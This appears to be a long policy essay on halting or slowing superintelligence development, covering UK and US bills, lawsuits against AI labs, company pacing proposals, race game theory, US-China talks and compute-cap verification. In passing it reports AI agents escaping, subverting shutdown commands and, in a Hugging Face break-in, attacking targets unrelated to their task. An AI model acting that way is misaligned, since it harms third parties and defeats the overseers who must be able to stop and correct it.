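ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft text, defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids the problem of comparing machines with people on thousands of tasks. But nobody could safely test whether a system met the definition, so most of the practical work falls to the draft's rules on "precursors":

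- *Skills.* The draft lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Deliberately making an AI system materially better at any of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence.
- *Automated research.* Developers could not try to have AI carry out a substantial part of AI research unless a person approved the goals and methods before each stage.
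- *Compute.* Large suppliers would have to record who used their computing capacity, how much they used and, where known, for what purpose.

An individual who broke the main prohibitions could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Good intentions would not be a defence. The court would also normally have to order the model destroyed.

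The draft goes further than Miotti's description suggests. A program that tests a bank's security by breaking into its computers uses the same skill as one that breaks in to steal. An AI agent that runs an online business well is acquiring money. The leading laboratories already use AI for a growing share of their own research, so a company doing this in Britain might immediately have to change how it works. There is a good reason for this breadth, because a ban on finished superintelligence alone might take effect too late. But it means the bill would restrict current AI development as well as ban a future system.

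Three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 members of both houses of parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but it was willing to consider narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and Mondaq's lawyers thought this one unlikely to get much further.

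### The American ban and pause

Sanders introduced a similar bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the House the next day. The legislation would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. ControlAI advised on it too, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that officials would adjust each year. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify, fine-tune or release such a system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors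 also want a "corporate death penalty".

This is a low threshold, a hundredth of the cap Aguirre proposes. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about twice the bill's threshold to train GPT-4 in 2022, so the pause would cover models several generations old. If applied literally, a ban on modifying them could also stop a developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault, or researchers from doing safety work that is supposed to make a pause worthwhile.

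The problem with the permanent ban is that descriptions of it differ on which AI it would cover. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields. A model that only equalled a competent professional at many office jobs might be illegal under the first wording but not the second.

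*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the most direct criticism of the bill. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The magazine has a point, because *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, and cites recent escapes by AI agents as the reason for acting. The sponsors could answer that such systems should be illegal. But that would mean withdrawing existing products, which voters are less likely to support than a ban on a machine nobody has built.

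Both bills were still in committee when the elections changed the balance of power. Sanders plans to reintroduce his when the new Congress meets in January. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, another 40 representatives and 11 senators would be needed.

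Smaller measures have a better chance of being adopted. In July, members of both parties sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Wiblin expects wide support for protecting models from theft and tightening controls on chip exports to China, and perhaps for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. None of these measures would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but some would make restraint easier later by helping the government learn what companies are doing.

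The timing of the bills fits the pattern of earlier accidents. Both followed within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot". As in Germany after Fukushima, an organised movement was already in place to make use of the event. More than 125 British parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's campaign by the time Sobel argued for his bill in PoliticsHome, a British political magazine. But the German government was prepared to act, while the British and American governments both opposed a ban.

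### Asking a court to stop the companies

On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

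The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, endangering the public and failing to protect other people's computers from unauthorised access. They also cite the companies' own statements. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly. California law also prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, which could matter a great deal after a summer of break-ins.

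This approach doesn't need a definition of superintelligence, but a judge would need a way to decide whether one model is more capable than another. That would be difficult because models often improve at some tasks while getting worse at others. The order would also preserve the current ranking of the five companies, while developers outside the case could overtake them all.

The Calvert Cliffs ruling slowed nuclear plants by making an existing regulator apply an existing law more strictly. No American agency licenses advanced AI, so the San Francisco court would have to impose and supervise the freeze itself. The full order is therefore unlikely. A narrower order, perhaps on how companies isolate their tests, seems more realistic because it would rest on break-ins that have already happened rather than on a forecast.

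State governments have brought related cases against OpenAI. Florida sued in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI announced its training pause after Florida's September filing. The company had also just disclosed several security incidents, including break-ins at government websites, so it is impossible to say how much the lawsuit influenced the pause.

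### Investors, lobbyists and China

The pressure against limits is much stronger than it was for any of the earlier technologies. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that investors have priced the leading companies on the assumption that their models will keep improving. A permanent ban on superintelligence would rule out some of the improvement they paid for.

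In November 2025, Public Citizen estimated political spending by large technology companies at $1.1 billion and blamed it for attacks on state AI laws. Public Citizen is now suing several of those companies, and they lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the figure is a poor measure of spending against AI rules. Still, it matters which side the money supports. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies had a commercial reason to help opponents of nuclear power, but no equally rich industry would profit from a halt to AI.

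In 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower AI development. But Public Citizen, in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, accuses the industry of warning about cyberattacks while trying to weaken or block safeguards. A company can sincerely call for a slowdown and still oppose some safeguards, because it may want a rule that slows everyone but not one that it thinks would hurt it more than its rivals.

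Trump mainly argues that the United States has to stay ahead of China. His Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out compulsory licences for new models, but includes some national security measures. Smaller countries instead compete for investment from AI companies. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who argues for British leadership on the issue, complains in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that governments are desperate to attract investment from the same companies they might need to restrict.

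### Why organisations drop AI systems

Organisations do abandon AI projects, often without government pressure. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why. They reviewed about 160 sources and sorted the possible reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from people affected, technical difficulties, internal politics, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

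The first set came from a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. Chappidi and Singh searched it for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and excluded systems that had only been changed or had later returned to use, which left 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed in 81 of these cases. About half involved complaints from the public or outside experts, and about two-fifths involved the law. But 85% of the systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them.

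The second set came from a survey of 28 people who work on AI. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Here the reasons were mostly practical. Technical difficulties played a part in 14 of the 17 cases, and ethical concerns in three. Many of these projects ended before anyone outside the organisation could have heard of them.

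Both sets of cases are biased. A database of controversies naturally contains systems that people found objectionable, and 17 cases from volunteers are too few to support a general rate. The contrast between them still suggests that public records exaggerate the role of ethics. For example, Stanford University's language model Alpaca drew criticism for producing misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost when it was taken down. Historians who look for restraint in lists of cancelled technologies face the same difficulty.

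Dropping a product also does very little to restrain the technology behind it. A council that removes a biased chatbot doesn't reduce anyone's ability to build a better one. Some abandoned systems come back in another form or place. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh. In the survey, one organisation stopped building a language model meant to compete with the industry, and found it cheaper or easier to get one from outside. Decisions like that send more customers to the largest developers. Restraining advanced AI would require every organisation able to build it to hold back, including those that expect to make the most money from it.

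### Three conditions that helped before

Maas suggested that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money in the meantime, when it had a single owner, and when the public already disliked it.

AI falls far short of the first condition. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria had no sales to lose, but AI developers sell each generation of models and use the revenue to attract money for the next. Governments cancelled the nuclear aircraft and many other projects when the work had become expensive without producing anything useful, a stage AI developers never reach. A fall in investment could still create such a stage, but developers would then be abandoning the work for financial reasons, and investors might return.

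Restraint is easier because few companies can afford to train the most capable models, although no single owner could stop advanced AI as Washington could stop work on Sundial. The lawyers in San Francisco could name the main American developers in one complaint, and a regulator would have only a few companies to watch. The small number of developers also weakens the unilateralist's curse. This advantage will shrink as the cost of reaching a given ability falls, and it has already gone for models that companies have released for anyone to download.

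Public aversion is the condition that AI meets best. It is widespread and crosses party lines, and developers have already lost building sites because of it. But unlike human cloning, AI has many daily users, including people who think it is moving too fast. These users may support limits on future systems but resent losing current ones, so campaigners have reason to distinguish the two more carefully than the American bill does. Campaigners also have little time, because AI systems improve every few months. German opponents of nuclear power took more than 20 years to get from the protests at Wyhl to a place in government, and reactors were not improving at that pace.

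## Whether rival AI developers would stop

A common objection to banning or pausing AI is that it would restrain only those who obey. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could take the lead, and if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI could. By this argument, even a developer that fears superintelligence should try to build it first, because someone else will build it anyway and might take less care. The argument holds only under some conditions, which simple models of a race help to identify.

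### Two games

Game theorists call the most pessimistic version a *prisoner's dilemma*. Police question two suspects separately, and whatever one does, the other gets a shorter sentence by betraying him. So they betray each other, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does, and a hare if not. Hunters who trust each other can cooperate without anyone to enforce the deal.

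Carlsmith argues that an AI race could be a stag hunt. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. For either country, the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose that, if people survive, a country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.4, and a shared world at 0.7, and that it values extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. All these numbers are illustrative. The table shows the value the country can expect on average.

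| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.33 |

The country's best move is to match its rival. If the rival waits, rushing would lower the expected value from 0.63 to 0.50. If the rival rushes, waiting would lower it from 0.33 to 0.16. Both countries prefer waiting together to racing, but if each assumes the other will rush, they will race.

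The country doesn't need to be certain of its rival. If *q* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is better when

0.63*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) > 0.50*q* + 0.33(1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above about 57%. As with the unilateralist's curse, extra rivals make cooperation harder. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them wait is 66% with four rivals and 39% with nine.

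### When rushing is always best

The result changes if the country values a shared world at less than about 0.56. Waiting together is then worth less than the 0.50 it would get from rushing alone, so it does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Both countries would still prefer waiting together to racing as long as a shared world is worth more than about 0.37. Between these two values they face a prisoner's dilemma, and would need an agreement that punished cheating for both to wait.

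Fear of the rival can produce the same result. If a shared world is always worth the average of the other two, its value falls below 0.56 once a rival-led world is worth less than about 0.11. American leaders often talk as if a rival-led world were worth nothing. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares these remarks with a race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In that model, a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for any agreement.

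Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If a country believes superintelligence carries a 5% risk of extinction, whoever builds it, its expected payoff from rushing alone is 0.95. Its expected payoff from waiting is at most 0.70, even if waiting removes the risk completely. If its rival rushes, it still does better by rushing too. With these payoffs, a country could prefer to wait only if it thought the risk from rushing was above 30%.

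That is higher than many worried people's estimates, so Carlsmith's numbers may make cooperation look easier than it is. But the result also depends on how much a country values a shared world. If that value were 0.9, a country that thought waiting would cut the risk from 25% to 10% would expect 0.81 from waiting with its rival and 0.75 from rushing alone. So people who disagree about racing may disagree more about how bad it would be to share power with China than about how dangerous AI is.

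Each country in Carlsmith's example also believes that it would build superintelligence more safely than its rival, though they can't both be right. On the other hand, two hurried projects may be more dangerous than one. If racing carried an extinction risk above about 77%, a country with these values should wait even if its rival rushed.

### What company leaders have offered

In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. This is a reasonable position in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate, but it does not require him to give anything up while the others continue.

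Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something more definite in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

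1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause.

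Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause in training "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

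Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

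Amodei and Altman also disagree about what their companies can do without the government. Amodei wants an exemption from competition law, which may forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow down. Altman says companies don't need to wait for an exemption before they start improving safety. He is right about evaluators, but a joint limit on speed is much closer to the kind of agreement that competition law is meant to prevent.

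### What the companies have done

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has hired the consulting firm Accenture for this, at a cost of $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. In his November essay, Amodei also proposes a law with "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over AI research completely, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

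OpenAI has done the most to slow its own training. The Indian Express reports that the company paused training its most capable model for a little over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold afterwards while it added safeguards. But two weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

Google and xAI's main commitment since then is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

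Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor and no standard way of testing. None of its four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models. The companies have mostly agreed to let outsiders watch them, which could make a later agreement to slow down easier to trust.

### Who would benefit from a slower pace

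Amodei has a large financial stake in the outcome. When he published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says Anthropic is winning the race and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Karpf, who also studied the failed forecasts about human cloning, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

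The American Conservative goes further and calls the plan a cartel, because expensive rules would be hardest on small companies. It also questions the independence of METR, an evaluator that Amodei suggests. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister.

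These are good reasons for a government to choose the evaluators and set the limits, but weaker reasons for having no limits, because a rule can help Anthropic and still make AI safer. The other leaders have mixed interests too. *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, in International Business Times, reports that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres and that Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while concerns about safety were growing.

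Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulating companies within one country than about restraining rival countries, though he is still fairly pessimistic about national regulation. A government can punish companies that rush, which changes their incentives and means they don't have to trust each other, but nobody has that authority over the United States and China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

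Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's essay. Within three days Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

Even so, the US and Chinese governments have started to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Trump set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to the White House announcement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said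 in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never launch major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Xi did call for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear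 weapons.

None of this limits what either country can build. Competition also continued during the talks. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A Taiwanese scholar quoted in the article thinks Xi aims to keep talking and drag things out.

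A country that thinks the danger is small has no reason to wait, but evidence of serious accidents could change its mind. This effect of warnings may be the most useful result so far. In one situation in the KU Leuven model, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. The country behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

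### The United Nations meetings

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September, a week summarised in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". But Trump told the assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

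On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke to the Security Council. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe, but that the problem was bigger than any one company. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Delangue was more worried about only a few companies and countries having powerful AI, and defended models that anyone can download.

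The governments were divided. Britain and France wanted stronger public control, and China's ambassador called for better regulation and cooperation across borders. White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

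China supports regulation in general, but that falls short of offering to stop, and nobody has tested whether it would accept a limit that applied equally to it and the United States. For now the United States is the clearer obstacle, since it leads in AI and has publicly refused global controls. Smaller countries could still exert some pressure. Aguirre wants them to close their markets to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

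### A lead held by democracies

Some people would rather rely on power than on an agreement. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in advanced AI by developing it quickly and restricting adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then use its military superiority to pressure other countries to join its camp, and offer them a share of AI's benefits if they did.

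In the race model, a country with a secure lead can wait without being left behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A two-year lead could allow up to two years of safety work before the rival caught up, and chip controls might extend that time. Amodei can therefore ask the United States both to slow down and to protect its lead, which The New Indian Express sees as a contradiction.

The most obvious of the plan's three weaknesses is timing. The coalition first has to race to build up a lead, and it may then discover the danger too late or refuse to give up its lead. Trump's promise to keep America in the lead gives little reason to expect that he would give it up.

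The US lead over China may also be smaller than the gap in chips suggests, because a country can catch up by stealing models, renting foreign computers or finding better methods. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The third problem is that China could see the plan as a threat. Rivals rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it protected the American lead, and the entente openly seeks military superiority. If China's leaders believed that losing the race would leave them permanently at the coalition's mercy, they would have good reason to race harder or to attack before the coalition won. Citizens of the democracies would also have to trust their governments with more power than any government has ever had.

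### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one country tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might start with spying and covert damage to training runs, then move to cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt used to run Google. Wang then ran a company that supplied AI developers with training data, and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

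The threat could help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a shared world is worth 0.5, so waiting together is worth 0.45 and rushing alone 0.50. If the rival has an even chance of stopping the rush and returning both sides to waiting, rushing is worth

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.45 − *c*)

where *c* is the cost of the damage. Waiting is then better whenever *c* is above 0.05. Fairly modest damage would be enough here because there is little to gain from rushing. A country that expected to gain much more would need a more credible or more destructive threat.

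Carlsmith sees one advantage in this kind of deterrence, which is that it could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if a country learns to protect its projects. Iraq responded to the bombing of its reactor by working in secret, and AI developers could spread their work among many sites or bury their data centres.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it sounds. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation waits for an attack, which is hard to miss, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, using incomplete intelligence about what a training run might produce. It could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If it bombed a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, it could start a nuclear war.

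AI agents that break into computers on their own make this worse, because a government could mistake an accidental break-in for a rival's attack. The new channel between Washington and Beijing might help, if each side believed the other's explanation.

Countries could also combine an agreement with the threat of sabotage. Carlsmith suggests that they might build data centres to be easy to attack, so that either side could stop the other if cooperation broke down. Each would then have less to fear from the other's cheating, but would have to leave some of its most valuable property exposed to its main rival.

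## Whether a halt could be verified and kept up

Leaving data centres open to attack would reassure a rival only if the rival knew where they all were. Any agreement to stop needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. The most detailed plan is a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which advocates a halt, and wrote it to show what the prohibition in the October 2025 statement could look like in practice.

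### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in nearly every other country, by offering security and access to AI or, if that failed, by imposing sanctions.

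The central rule limits the compute used to train a model:

- *Above 10^24 operations.* Nobody may train the model.
- *Between 10^22 and 10^24.* Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- *Below 10^22.* Developers can do as they like.

The cap is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill and a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much training as the draft would allow. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a cap that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

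To enforce the cap, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would take two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations.

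Governments would also track new chips as they left the factory. Inspectors in the data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and at first they would need constant physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could later replace some of the inspections.

The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Officials would interview researchers, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

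Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. The halt might end once alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on which methods worked, and once governments had set up a jointly monitored project to resume development. These conditions are more specific than those in the October statement, though Scher and colleagues leave the details open. They expect that the halt could last decades.

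### Chips and uranium

Developers need data, algorithms and chips. The first two are information, which people can copy in seconds. Chips are physical objects, and a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them to train, according to Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Barnett is another MIRI researcher and helped to write the draft agreement. (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

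Nuclear material is easier to recognise than chips, which give off nothing distinctive. It emits radiation, and enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth. But a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, whereas 100,000 H100s fill a large building and draw about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites and electricity records can reveal such a site. A large training project is therefore probably harder to hide than a bomb's worth of plutonium, though a small stock of chips is easier.

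Chips are also easier to control at the source than uranium. Many countries mine uranium, and about a dozen can enrich it, while a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips and depend on a few suppliers of memory and chipmaking machines. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and a halt depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

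Civilian use complicates verification more for chips than for uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so a treaty can allow that grade and forbid higher ones. The same AI chip can answer customers' questions or train a new model, so inspectors have to know what each chip is doing as well as where it is. A cap on all large training runs avoids the "dead zone" problem of telling military models from civilian ones, but inspectors would still need access to military data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since Washington and Moscow opened nuclear sites to each other under them despite deep distrust.

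The comparison between plutonium and compute becomes less accurate over time, because a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, while the compute needed for a given level of AI falls every year.

### How long a cap would last

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose regulators set a cap at a tenth of what it would take to train a dangerous model today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, that margin lasts

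log 10 ÷ log *f* years

This is about two years if *f* is 3 and about seven months if *f* is 60. A hundredfold margin lasts only twice as long, so even a very cautious cap works for only a limited time unless research slows too. The limit on unmonitored chips would have the same problem: if *f* is 3, regulators would have to cut it from 16 chips to less than one within about two and a half years to keep the same level of protection.

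The draft's margin may already be modest. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is at most a hundred times the draft's cap. If research continued as before, a developer who obeyed the cap could match those models in about four years at the slower rate, or a little over a year at the faster one.

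The rate may also change without warning. In November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predict unseen code after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

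Both bigger training runs and better methods reduce the error, so caps won't necessarily wear out seven times as fast. OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly the automation of research, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years and then benefited from the delayed work all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

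If gw is right, progress may slow down again. Even so, if regulators had set a cap in January 2026 based on the previous three years' trend, it would have been wrong by spring. AI's contribution to research makes the trend even harder to predict. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), another METR report found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of the speed-up.

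### Measuring something other than compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits based partly on prediction error, and to cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on prediction error doesn't loosen when training becomes more efficient.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. IT之家 gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower error than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of ability (137 against 149). A limit on error would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and auditors inside the companies.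 The MIRI draft counts the operations in all stages of training, including reinforcement learning, but its cap becomes less effective over time.

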